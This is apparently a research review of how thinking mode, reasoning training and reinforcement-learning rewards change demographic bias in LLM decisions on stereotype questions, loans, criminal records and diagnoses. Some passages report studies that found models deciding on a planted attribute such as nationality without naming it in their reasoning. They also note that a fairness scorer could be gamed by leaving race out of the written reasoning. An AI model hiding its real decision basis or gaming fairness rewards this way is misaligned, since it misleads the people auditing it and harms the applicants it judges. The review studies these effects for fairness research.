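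A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens word associations in general. It used neutral words, like "restore" and "cause", that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant words. Reasoning had no significant effect on these associations, which rose slightly for GPT and Claude. Apsel and Jones suggest that models may draw on values that developers emphasised during training when they reason. If so, reasoning reduces bias scores only in models that have learned to avoid stereotypes, and RLVR on mathematics alone might not lead to the same reduction.

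A low score also doesn't guarantee fair decisions. If a model identifies the test in its reasoning, it can score zero by splitting the words evenly, but it can't do that when deciding on a single loan application. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may do better on this task and still be biased in other ways.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested verdicts on moral dilemmas in five newer models. Ten of the scenarios came in three versions with different demographic details. With thinking on, the number of these scenarios that received inconsistent verdicts fell in three of the five models and rose in none. It fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5, and stayed at one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

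These changes are tiny, and the measure ignores which group gets the harsher verdict. Claude also hardly reasoned, averaging 33 tokens compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. When Madur reworded ten other scenarios without changing their meaning, Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on all ten without thinking and on nine with it, a change of about the same size in the opposite direction.

### Training on written reasoning

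Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, also conclude that reasoning reduces bias, but their main experiment tests the effect of training. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a grandfather and granddaughter trying to book a cab on Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The ambiguous version leaves this out, so the right answer is "unknown". Another adds that the granddaughter was struggling with the app.

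The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a larger model's reasoning about general reading questions, keeping only the reasoning that led to the correct answer. They compared this with fine-tuning on the answers alone and with telling the original models to think step by step. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered ambiguous questions correctly.

| Method | Age | Religion | Nationality |
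|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.8% | 12.5% | 15.3% |
| Told to think step by step | 12.9% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Trained on answers only | 71.3% | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| Trained on reasoning and answers | 75.8% | 90.2% | 82.5% |

Training on answers alone produced between 73% and 92% of the improvement, probably because some of the reading questions have no answer in the text, and the model learned to say so whether or not its training data included reasoning. Reasoning was more useful when the text did contain the answer. On age questions of this kind, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 93.3% with reasoning in the training data but fell to 63.8% without it.

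Telling a model to think step by step, which is the closest of these methods to switching thinking on, lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions in seven of the nine combinations of model and topic. So the results of Kabra and colleagues support training on good reasoning, but not the claim that reasoning when answering reduces bias.

### The case for amplification

Wu, Nian and colleagues (2025) also used BBQ in *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary instruct models. The reasoning models were more accurate, but Wu and colleagues write that these models did not reduce bias and often amplified it.

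The bias score behind this conclusion is hard to interpret because the paper either defines it backwards or reads it backwards. For ambiguous questions, the paper defines the score as the share of answers other than "unknown" that go against the stereotype, so a higher score is better. But it describes the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as similar or worse in 9 of 11 categories, and those are the nine in which the model's score rose or stayed the same.

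Accuracy helps show whether stereotyped answers increased, because any answer other than "unknown" to an ambiguous question is wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter models, wrong answers fell from 18% in the instruct version to 10% in the reasoning version, while the score fell from 0.56 to 0.51. If the score counts answers against the stereotype, stereotyped answers fell from about 8% of all ambiguous questions (0.18 × 0.44) to 5% (0.10 × 0.49). If it counts answers that fit the stereotype, they fell from 10% to 5%. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the same calculation gives either a fall of almost half or hardly any change. None of these rough figures shows a clear increase in stereotyped answers.

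*Investigating Thinking Behaviours* used a better measure, the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones. The reasoning models still did worse than the instruct models on ambiguous questions at all three sizes tested. The study also switched thinking off in two of the reasoning models by starting their reasoning with a sentence saying it was finished.

| Model, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Bias, thinking on | Bias, thinking off |
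|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's reasoning | 84.3% | 26.1% | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's reasoning | 78.9% | 63.6% | 7.9 | 9.2 |

The Qwen2.5 instruct model of the same size, which also reasoned before answering, had an accuracy of 92.9% and a bias of 3.4. Comparing the models therefore suggests that reasoning models are more biased, while comparing one model with thinking on and off suggests that thinking reduces bias. Both can be true if training on R1's reasoning made the model worse at these questions and thinking partly offset the harm. However, the models also differ in their other training data, and an accuracy of 26% suggests that switching thinking off itself impaired the model.

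Both camps could be right about the same answers from the Qwen model. If its net bias was in the stereotyped direction, about 43% of all answers were stereotyped and 30% counter-stereotyped without thinking. With thinking, the shares were about 11% and 5%. Thinking reduced both kinds of error, and stereotyped answers fell by roughly three quarters, but their share of the wrong answers rose from 59% to 71%.

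Reasoning can also lead a model into an error it was about to avoid. In one response to the cab question, a reasoning model first gives the answer as unknown, then adds assumptions about age and technology and ends with a biased answer. Three annotators read the reasoning behind 300 wrong answers and found that 85% repeated a stereotype as a justification and 74% added irrelevant information, though their agreement was only moderate. When the researchers asked the models to check their reasoning for these two faults, bias on ambiguous questions fell by about half. *Mind the Gap*, by Hira, Goyal and colleagues, likewise found in four languages that reasoning often contains stereotypes that do not appear in the final answers.

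### Flips that thinking resolves and creates

BBQ tests what a model assumes when it lacks information, but a lender or court gives it a full record and wants a decision. Pan and colleagues tested this with thinking on and off in three open models of 32 billion parameters: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. They used 5,000 records from each of three datasets:

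- Adult is the earlier test of predicting incomes above $50,000 from census records.
- COMPAS contains criminal records, and the model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.
- Credit contains card accounts, and the model predicts whether the holder will miss the next payment.

A fixed template turned each record into a short description. The researchers changed only the person's sex and the matching pronouns in Adult and Credit, and swapped "White" and "Non-White" in COMPAS. They turned thinking off by giving the model an empty reasoning block. Both modes used greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token.

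Over all nine combinations of model and dataset, the pairs divide as follows.

| | Same answer with thinking | Different answers with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer without thinking** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| **Different answers without thinking** | 620 | 68 |

Thinking resolved 620 flips and created 3,508. The flip rate rose from 1.7% to 8.6%, with increases in all nine combinations. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller samples from Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, where prompting the models to reason resolved 82 flips and created 614. Neither model has a built-in thinking mode, so the increase in flips doesn't seem to require RLVR.

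#### Following the gap through the reasoning

To see when the two answers diverge, Pan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at ten points:

1. They split the reasoning for each version into ten parts of equal length.
2. They gave the model the record and the first part, closed the reasoning and forced it to answer.
3. They took the model's probability of "yes" at that point, rescaled as in Tamkin and colleagues' test.
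4. They subtracted the probability of "yes" for one version from that for the other, then repeated the process with the first two parts, the first three and so on.

In the pairs with a created flip, the average gap, ignoring direction, rose from 0.024 without thinking to 0.835 at the end of the reasoning. In the pairs with a resolved flip, it shrank from 0.143 to 0.022. Typically, the answer to one version stayed the same while the answer to the other moved towards or away from it. Pan and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the model's confidence and, with it, any bias in the reasoning.

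The measurements support the point about confidence better than the point about bias. The researchers sorted the pairs by how they ended, so the gap had to widen in pairs that ended in disagreement and close in pairs that ended in agreement. The same pattern would appear if an irrelevant difference in wording made the two answers diverge. Reasoning that ends in a firm conclusion also leaves the model almost certain of its answer, however it reached that conclusion.

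### Instability as an explanation

Thinking created many more flips than it resolved, partly because there were so few to resolve. Without thinking, QwQ-32B answered "no" to both versions in 4,981 of the 5,000 COMPAS pairs and flipped in only 15, all of which thinking resolved. With thinking on, the model answered "yes" to both versions in 2,431 pairs and "no" to both in 2,218, so it was separating high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. This makes some cases borderline, and the answers in those cases flip easily.

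Across all settings, the answers after thinking differed in 9.9% of the pairs that had flipped before and 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed, so an earlier flip made a later one only slightly more likely. Qwen3-32B on Adult was an exception, with rates of 30% and 7%. If the flips reflected stable biases against particular people, the link would probably be stronger.

Pan and colleagues' own calculation points the same way. They assume that thinking changes "no" to "yes" with probability *p* and "yes" to "no" with probability *q*, independently for each version and at the same rate for both groups. The expected numbers are

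created = 2p(1 − p) × (pairs with two "no" answers) + 2q(1 − q) × (pairs with two "yes" answers)

resolved = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] × (pairs with different answers)

For QwQ on COMPAS, *p* is 0.52 and *q* is 0, so a model with no demographic effect would create about 2,487 flips and resolve 8. The actual counts were 351 and 15. The calculation predicts more created flips than resolved ones in all nine combinations. It overestimates the created flips because the two versions share nearly all their text, so their answers tend to change together. Pan and colleagues accept that the imbalance follows from the model's starting answers but still describe the created flips as bias.

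Pan and colleagues are right that sampling can't explain the increase, because greedy decoding involves no random choices. But even under greedy decoding, a single changed word can alter an early step in the reasoning, and hundreds of later tokens then build on that step. Measuring this sensitivity requires placebo pairs, which differ only in wording that shouldn't affect the answer, and Pan and colleagues report none. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to medical questions almost as often after a paraphrase as after a gender swap, so placebo pairs might well flip about as often as demographic pairs here.

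Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, calculate how much a demographic effect adds to the flip rate. If a model answers "yes" with probability *q*₁ for one version and *q*₀ for the other, and the two answers are independent, the expected flip rate is

F = q₁(1 − q₁) + q₀(1 − q₀) + (q₁ − q₀)²

The first two terms add up to the average rate at which two runs on the same unchanged record give different decisions, and only the last term comes from the demographic effect. An effect of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 1 point to the flip rate, and an effect of 2 points adds 0.04 points.

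Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often six models gave different answers when rerun on the same medical cases, and found rates from 2.5% to 23.7%. With greedy decoding, three of the four models they ran locally never changed their answers. Simple reruns would therefore be a misleading baseline for Pan and colleagues' experiment, since they would probably show almost no instability. Placebo pairs with small changes in wording, such as "this individual" for "this person", would be more useful. If these pairs produced a similar number of flips with thinking on, most of the 3,508 flips in the experiment would have nothing to do with sex or race.

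### Flips with a clear direction

The created flips split fairly evenly. In 1,638 of them, the model answered "yes" only for the male or White version, and in 1,870 only for the other one. But this total mixes predictions of high income with predictions of crime and default, so effects in different datasets could cancel out. In five of the nine combinations, the split is close enough to even to be chance. The other four have a clear direction:

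- QwQ-32B predicted default only for the woman in 363 created flips and only for the man in 232.
- QwQ-32B predicted reoffending only for the non-White defendant in 269 and only for the White one in 82.
- The model trained on R1's reasoning predicted reoffending only for the non-White defendant in 116 and only for the White one in 63.
- On Credit, the same model predicted default only for the man in 276 and only for the woman in 207.

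The first case disadvantages women, the next two disadvantage non-White defendants, and the last disadvantages men. Instability alone would not favour one side so consistently, although "Non-White person" is an unusual phrase in a criminal record, which may explain part of the COMPAS effect.

Identifying what thinking changed requires comparing these effects with the models' effects without thinking. The pair counts allow this comparison for two of the models. Each effect in the table is the difference in the rate of "yes" predictions, in percentage points.

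| Model and dataset | Flip rate, off | Flip rate, on | Net effect, thinking off | Net effect, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, Adult | 3.2% | 9.0% | 2.1, higher income for men | 0.4, higher income for men |
| QwQ, Credit | 2.5% | 12.0% | 2.1, more defaults for men | 2.6, more defaults for women |
| QwQ, COMPAS | 0.3% | 7.0% | 0.3, more reoffending for White people | 3.7, more reoffending for non-White people |
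| R1-trained Qwen, Adult | 2.0% | 13.3% | 0.8, higher income for men | 0.6, higher income for men |
| R1-trained Qwen, Credit | 0.2% | 9.7% | 0.0 | 1.4, more defaults for men |
| R1-trained Qwen, COMPAS | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.3, more reoffending for non-White people | 3.7, more reoffending for non-White people |

On Adult, thinking nearly tripled QwQ's flip rate but removed most of its tendency to predict higher incomes for men. Without thinking, 134 flips favoured the man and 27 the woman; with thinking, 235 favoured the man and 217 the woman. An auditor would therefore conclude that thinking made the model more biased if they used the flip rate, but less biased if they used Δ.

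On Credit, the gap between men and women reversed direction when QwQ used thinking. Without thinking, QwQ predicted default only for the man in 114 pairs and only for the woman in 10. With thinking, those counts were 233 and 365. Pan and colleagues' measure of group disparity ignores direction, so it rose by only half a point, from about 2.1 to 2.6, even though the gap shifted by 4.7 points.

The COMPAS results are the strongest evidence that thinking can create a demographic effect. Without thinking, both models showed almost no effect, though mainly because they rarely predicted reoffending. The R1-trained model also mostly refused to answer without thinking, which left only 1,430 of the 5,000 pairs usable.

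Pan and colleagues argue that thinking moves both groups' predictions almost equally, so an audit of group rates would miss the problem. Their pair counts contradict this for QwQ on COMPAS. In their group figures, thinking changed "no" to "yes" for 52.5% of White defendants and 51.5% of non-White ones, but the pair counts imply about 50% and 54%.

Evenly split flips could still hide real effects. A model might treat being a woman as a sign of lower risk for a married applicant and higher risk for a single one, and the two would cancel out in Δ. Placebo pairs would help detect this, and so would checking whether the same kinds of applicants gain or lose each time.

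The direction of the demographic effect also depends on the task. In the loan audit, QwQ-32B favoured women and minority applicants after reasoning, but when it predicted missed payments or new crimes, its reasoning led it to disadvantage women and non-White people.

### Which measure supports which view

Tests of hiring decisions also give mixed results. Karvonen and Marks found smaller gaps between groups when models reasoned in writing, whereas *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found no consistent effect in 18 models that judged anonymised resumes containing subtle cultural cues. When the models compared candidates directly, asking for a written rationale reduced the gap in nine models and increased it in the other nine.

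Word-association scores and the number of stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions give the best support for the view that thinking reduces bias. Flip rates and the share of wrong answers that are stereotyped support the opposite view. The small increases that Liu and colleagues measured in yes-or-no decisions when their models reasoned first also support it, but their measure ignores direction, so extra noise would raise it too. Δ, which matters most to a group of applicants as a whole, supports neither view in general. In Pan and colleagues' data, thinking reduced Δ in one case, reversed it in another and created it in others.

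None of these experiments isolates the effect of RLVR, because none tests the same model before and after RLVR in both thinking modes. A study that did could use the decomposition above to separate the effect of changed weights from the effect of longer reasoning.

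## The view that the reward decides: reinforcement learning on the decisions themselves

On this view, the reward for loan or hiring decisions determines how training changes a demographic effect. That is almost true by definition if the reward openly favours a group. The harder cases are rewards that look neutral and those that developers design to remove bias.

### How a neutral reward can create a large gap

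Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans to two groups of equal size. The applications look identical on paper except for the group. In group A, 55% of borrowers repaid, and in group B, 45% did. The model earns 1 for approving someone who repaid or rejecting someone who didn't, and 0 otherwise. If it approves a share *a* of group A and a share *b* of group B, its average reward is

½[0.55a + 0.45(1 − a)] + ½[0.45b + 0.55(1 − b)] = 0.50 + 0.05(a − b)

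A model that ignores the group earns a reward of 0.50, however many people it approves. It can earn the highest possible reward, 0.55, by approving all of group A and none of group B, so a 10-point difference in repayment rates leads to a 100-point difference in approval rates.

GRPO would move the model towards this extreme gradually. Among 100 applicants from group A, the 55 who repaid push the model towards approval and the 45 who defaulted push it towards denial. The net push is towards approval whatever the current approval rate, so training doesn't settle at 55%. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can stop the drift early. If the penalty has weight β and the model starts by approving half of each group, the reward minus the penalty is highest when the log-odds of approval are 0.10/β for group A and −0.10/β for group B. With β at 0.04, the model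 would approve about 92% of group A and 8% of group B, still a gap of about 85 points.

Rewarding the model for accurate probabilities avoids this. Suppose the model states a probability of repayment *p* and receives a reward of −(y − p)², where *y* is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. When a share *q* of similar borrowers repay, the average reward is highest at p = q. The model would therefore learn to state 55% for group A and 45% for group B, a gap of 10 points. The lender still has to choose a cutoff, but now does so openly, whereas the first reward builds that choice into the model. A cutoff of 50% brings back the 100-point gap, while a cutoff of 40% approves everyone.

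Real applicants also differ in their finances, which makes the gap smaller. If an applicant's finances imply a 90% chance of repayment in group A and 80% in group B, approval is the best decision under the first reward in both cases. The group changes the best decision only when the two chances fall on opposite sides of 50%, so the size of the gap depends on how many applicants are borderline.

### Training a model to follow a planted rule

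*Do models say what they learn?* trained a model to approve loan applications from Canadians and reject those from Americans, an extreme case in which one attribute fully determines the right answer. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and invented applicants with random ages, genders, occupations, education levels and nationalities. Every applicant requested $5,000 and spent about as much as they earned, so the finances gave little reason to prefer one applicant to another.

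The prompt didn't reveal the nationality rule. It told the model to assess whether the applicant would repay and to write its reasoning first. The model wrote eight responses per applicant. Each response could earn up to 2 points for the right decision and up to 1 for a valid answer in the right format.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. After training, it followed the rule almost perfectly on 2,000 new applicants, which corresponds to an effect size of about 99 points. Training it to favour Americans instead worked about as well.

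The researchers then tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned all but one of them, including a rule to approve people who spent more than they earned. It only partially learned the rule to approve only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree.

#### How often the reasoning named the attribute

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response mentioned the attribute and whether it used the attribute to justify the decision. Nationality appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% after, usually in a summary of the application and never as a stated reason. The share of responses mentioning gender rose from about 75% to 98%. But for most attributes, the trained model still gave the attribute as a reason fairly rarely, even though the attribute now determined almost every decision.

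The model's interpretation of the applicant's finances changed. In one pair, a 65-year-old administrator earns $63,265 and spends $64,355. The model treats the $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern when he is Canadian, but when he is American, it treats the shortfall as a sign of financial strain and adds that he may soon retire.

To test whether the decision depended on this reasoning, the researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so nationality mostly affected the decision through the reasoning. This is less surprising given that the reasoning often ends by stating whether the applicant is likely to repay. When the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, about 37% of the decisions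 stayed the same.

The researchers suggest that the admissions are missing because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, and the model never gave nationality as a reason before training. The results for other attributes support this. Training modestly increased how often the model cited an attribute if responses citing it had tended to be right beforehand, and modestly reduced it if they had tended to be wrong.

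The researchers did not try to raise the citation rate. One option would be to fine-tune the model first on responses that state the rule, so that reinforcement learning has that behavior to strengthen. Another would be to start from a reasoning model, although one of the researchers expected this to make no difference for nationality and gender.

The researchers describe the work as preliminary and below publication standard. They tested one model, and its earlier training as a chat assistant may have discouraged it from citing protected attributes. Their judge also read each response separately, so it couldn't detect reasoning that was inconsistent between responses. Under the rule that favoured people who spent more than they earned, the model held a surplus of $90 against one applicant because it was so small, but dismissed another applicant's deficit of $940 as insignificant. The judge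 counted such responses as citing net income, although no reader could have worked out the actual rule from either of these two.

The planted rules also held for every applicant, whereas group membership predicts repayment only weakly in the 55% and 45% example. The experiment shows that a model can learn a demographic rule from rewards alone, but not that it would find and exaggerate a weak pattern. Planting a rule that holds for 55% of applicants would test whether it does.

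### Training on real mortgage decisions

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real US mortgage applications from 2024. They first fine-tuned it on explanations and decisions that GPT-5 generated for 30,000 cases, then used GRPO on 15,000 cases, with a reward of 1 whenever the model's decision matched the lender's. The model wrote its reasoning, then an explanation, then the decision, so the reward applied to all three.

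Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 75.7% after fine-tuning and to 84.5% after GRPO. XGBoost, a standard method for data in tables, reached 87.5%. Lenders had approved about three quarters of the applications, so approving every application would be about 75% accurate. Of the two training stages, only GRPO clearly improved on that.

Cheng and colleagues don't report approval rates by group. They removed race, ethnicity and sex from the applications, but their sample application still gives the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues found that small open models denied more applications from minority neighbourhoods even without being rewarded for copying lenders. Adding that reward could strengthen or weaken the effect.

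For the study's fairness measure, people recruited online rated whether a decision seemed fair given the application. The average rating rose from 4.18 to 4.55 out of 5. The raters compared two messages about the same applicant, so they couldn't have noticed if the model treated similar applicants from different groups differently.

A further stage rewarded only readable and polite explanations to consumers, but it accidentally changed the decisions too. The published precision and recall imply that, with the consumer prompt, the model's approval rate rose from 75% to about 88% overall, and from 31% to about 62% among applicants whom lenders had denied. This is probably because good news is easier to phrase politely, so approvals earned more reward than denials. Cheng and colleagues conclude instead that the stage left decisions essentially unchanged, and accuracy with the consumer prompt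 did fall only slightly, from 84.0% to 82.5%. With the expert prompt, decisions hardly changed.

### A helpfulness reward that widens gaps

The reward can also come from a model that has its own biases. Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta studied this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). To start with as little bias as possible, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using scores from Skywork, a public reward model for response quality, as the reward. The training prompts were pairs of everyday requests where race or gender shouldn't change the advice, such as a white user and a Black user each asking about saving money.

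Ordinary GRPO made the responses more helpful, but it also widened the gaps by race and gender on DiscrimEval, Tamkin and colleagues' set of yes-or-no scenarios. The wider gaps were a side effect, since the training prompts were open-ended requests. The model also became less accurate on questions where the right answer is to treat two groups equally.

To find out why, Demir and colleagues had the reward model score each response under both versions of its prompt. Scores averaged about 0.24 points higher under the white version than the Black one, and under the male version than the female one. This constant preference doesn't affect GRPO, which only compares responses to the same prompt. But responses also scored higher under the version they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender after adjusting for the constant preference. GRPO therefore rewarded the model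 for tailoring its responses to the user's race or gender.

The researchers tried four ways to counter this:

- Response Matching penalizes differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two versions.
- Reward Symmetrization scores each response under both versions, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", and uses the average.
- Reward Expectation Matching penalizes the squared difference between the average scores of the two versions' responses.
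- Transformed Reward Expectation Matching makes the same comparison under a single version of the prompt, so that the reward model's constant preference cancels out.

All four methods slowed the growth of the gaps, but none prevented it. With Reward Expectation Matching, the final gap on DiscrimEval was still far above the starting level. The researchers also tested two of the methods with added training on requests where race or gender is relevant, and in both cases the gap ended at the same level as with ordinary GRPO. These results cover only Black and white people and men and women, the same groups as in the training data, so they can't show whether the methods help with other attributes.

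The methods did better on open-ended responses. Three language models judged whether the advice, tone and assumptions would be the same for the other group, and the transformed method scored highest. Response Matching did much worse on these responses than on yes-or-no decisions, where it had done well. When asked what a female change management executive does, the model trained with Response Matching made her a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". For a male executive, it listed ordinary management duties and added that gender doesn't matter.

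Testing only with BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, would not have revealed the problem, because every trained model improved on it, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO.

Developers can also correct the reward model before using it. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under explicit fairness constraints, such as equal error rates across groups. They prove that fairness then carries over from the reward model to the language model, and they set a limit on how much of it can be lost in training. They also report less bias in several models. The guarantee covers only the definition of fairness that the developer chose, which can conflict with other definitions.

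### Adding fairness to the reward

A lender could also penalize unequal treatment directly. In the repayment example, the average reward is 0.50 + 0.05Δ, where Δ is group A's approval rate minus group B's. Suppose the lender subtracts λ times the size of the gap from the reward. The model then does best with the full 100-point gap if λ is below 0.05, and with no gap if λ is above 0.05. A squared penalty, λΔ², shrinks the gap more gradually as λ increases. The best gap is then 0.05/(2λ), which is 10 points when λ is 0.25. With either penalty, equal approval rates lower accuracy from 55% to 50%, because group membership is the only information about repayment in this example.

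Research on such rewards has mostly targeted stereotypes in text. *REFINE-LM* (2024), an early example, used reinforcement learning to train a small model on top of a language model's word probabilities, without changing the language model. More recent work trains the language model itself with GRPO.

*FairReason* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with two kinds of fine-tuning, training each on about 3,000 questions. (Pan and Zhang's group is different from the one that tested thinking on census and criminal records.) GRPO did best, raising Qwen3-8B's score on ambiguous BBQ questions from 0.79 to 0.87. On a similar test with images, two other models' scores rose from 0.35 and 0.38 to 0.54. When about a fifth of the training data concerned bias and the rest reasoning, GRPO reduced stereotype scores by 10%, but the model kept only 88% of its original reasoning accuracy. The training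 and test questions came from the same benchmarks and covered the same kinds of bias, so the gains may not carry over to other attributes. The model may also have learned mainly that "unknown" is often the right answer.

*Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger gain, from 0.74 to 0.93, on a fairness score for Llama 3.1 after training on data about discrimination in China. That score also rates what the model writes, so it can't show whether the model would approve different people for a loan.

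*BiasGRPO* (2026) compares GRPO with DPO and PPO for reducing bias in generated text. In one of its tests, groups of two responses worked much worse than groups of four or eight. The reason may be the GRPO formula, which always gives the better of two responses an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, even if their scores are almost the same. If a learned reward model's scores are slightly noisy, a meaningless difference then has the same effect on training as a large one.

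#### Equal accuracy in medical diagnosis

*EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained models to diagnose diseases from medical images, with a reward of 1 for each correct diagnosis. In ordinary GRPO, most of the training signal comes from large patient groups because they supply most of the cases. EQPO divides each advantage by a factor that grows with the group's size and average reward, so small groups and difficult cases count for more. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another and both start equally accurate, the small group's share of the training signal rises from about 1% to 9%.

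On one model, the largest difference between groups in F1, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, was about 0.053 with EQPO and 0.092 with ordinary GRPO, a 43% reduction. EQPO can also work without demographic labels by grouping cases according to how often the model gets them right. On a second model, this version left a 27% smaller difference between groups in how often a positive diagnosis was correct than other methods for reducing bias did.

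This is the best evidence among these studies that a fairness method can help groups it hasn't been told about. It doesn't show, for example, that training for equal treatment by sex also reduces bias by religion, since EQPO still trains on the patients it groups. It also measures a different kind of fairness, because a model can diagnose men and women equally accurately and still give a different answer when only the patient's sex changes.

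### Fairness Reward Models

A developer can also use a fairness score without retraining the model. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) sample 32 chains of thought for each decision and give more weight to those that seem unbiased.

The scorer's training data came from four Llama models, which produced 255,000 reasoning steps while answering about 4,400 BBQ questions. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased, and the scorer, a 1-billion-parameter model, learned to predict the labels. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 75% of a sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 88%.

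For a new decision, the scorer rates every step between 0 and 1, and each chain's score *r* is the average of its steps. The chain's vote then has the weight

wₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

A low τ gives the fairest chains almost all the weight, while a high τ approaches an ordinary majority vote.

One example concerns a 21-year-old Black defendant with no prior charges. One chain calls his race a neutral factor, predicts a low risk of reoffending, and scores 0.931. Another treats his age and race as signs of higher risk, predicts a high risk, and scores 0.699. At τ = 0.2, the value used in most of the experiments, the first chain counts about 3.2 times as much as the second. If all 32 chains had one of these two scores, 8 low-risk chains would be enough to outvote the other 24.

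Hall and colleagues tested the method on criminal records, online comments and short biographies. It reduced the racial gap in false predictions of reoffending by 25% to 75%, gaps in the moderation of comments about religion and sexual orientation by up to 40%, and gender gaps in guessing people's occupations by more than 20%. Accuracy did not fall significantly, and on the comments it rose by about 4 percentage points. The largest gap, between comments that mention Christians and those that mention Muslims, fell by more than 10 points from above 60 but remained large.

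The scorer also worked on Mistral, although its training data included none of Mistral's reasoning. Gender gaps in the biographies fell by about a third. On criminal records, accuracy rose by more than 10%, but the racial gap in correctly identifying people who did reoffend was larger than with a majority vote. These results show that one scorer can work on new tasks and a new model. They are weaker evidence that it works on new attributes, because BBQ already covers race, gender, religion and sexual orientation.

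A more serious limitation is that the scorer can only penalize bias that appears in the text. QwQ-32B's reasoning about loans almost never cites gender, so its chains would probably all get high scores, whatever effect gender had on the decisions. The model with the planted nationality rule would pass for the same reason.

The scorer can also confuse mentioning a stereotype with using it. A chain that raised a stereotype about African Americans but based its decision on other factors scored 0.744, and one that used the stereotype in its decision scored 0.745. The scorer probably learned this confusion from GPT-4o-mini, which tended to label any mention of such a stereotype as biased. Reweighting can't change what the model writes, but if a developer used the same scores as a training reward, the model could get a higher reward by leaving race out of its reasoning while still using race to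 decide.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a detail that shouldn't matter. In the standard method, bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a clean prompt. SFT then trains it to repeat that response word for word when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as an argument for a wrong answer.

This can reduce the cue's influence, but it can also teach the model not to mention the cue, since the clean response never does. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested for this and proposed an alternative that rewards only equal behaviour. Their method works as follows:

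1. The model answers each version of the question 128 times.
2. A program measures how often the answers follow the cue. Let this rate be *p* with the cue and *p*₀ without it.
3. Each answer to the version with the cue gets the reward −(p − p₀)(T − p), where *T* is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't.

If the rates are 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The reward is zero when the rates are equal. It doesn't depend on the reasoning, so an answer that mentions the cue and resists it gets the same reward as one that ignores it.

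Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with both word-for-word imitation and rate matching, using arguments for wrong answers as the cue. They then tested six kinds of cue on much harder questions. Imitation reduced the trained cue's influence more than rate matching did. On the other five cues, the two methods worked equally well for Llama, but only rate matching reduced the average influence for GPT-OSS.

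The methods differed most in how often the models mentioned the cue. Among answers that still switched to the cued option, imitation substantially reduced these mentions in both models, even for cues that weren't in the training data. When the researchers instead trained a model on clean prompts to imitate responses to those same prompts, it mentioned the cue about as often as before. The drop therefore came from training across the clean and cued versions of a prompt, not from fine-tuning in general.

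Rate matching largely avoided this problem. It caused no significant drop in mentions of any of the five untrained cues, and GPT-OSS mentioned them more often on average. But GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often, so rewarding only outcomes doesn't guarantee that a model will keep mentioning a cue. The measure is also lenient, since it counts even indirect references to the cue, and some of the switches may have been due to chance.

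A lender could apply rate matching to loan decisions. The method can pull the approval rates for a man's and a woman's applications towards their average, since neither application is the clean version. If the model approves the man 60% of the time and the woman 50%, the target is 55%. Approving the man then earns −0.02 and rejecting him earns +0.03, while approving the woman earns +0.025 and rejecting her earns −0.025. The lender would also need to reward accuracy, because the model could match the two rates perfectly by approving everyone.

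This would take much more computation if the effects were small. Even with 128 answers, the measured approval rate for a borderline application is typically off by about 4 percentage points, twice the size of many effects in the loan audit. These errors should average out over many applications, but the lender would need far more than the 64 questions that were enough for the planted cues.

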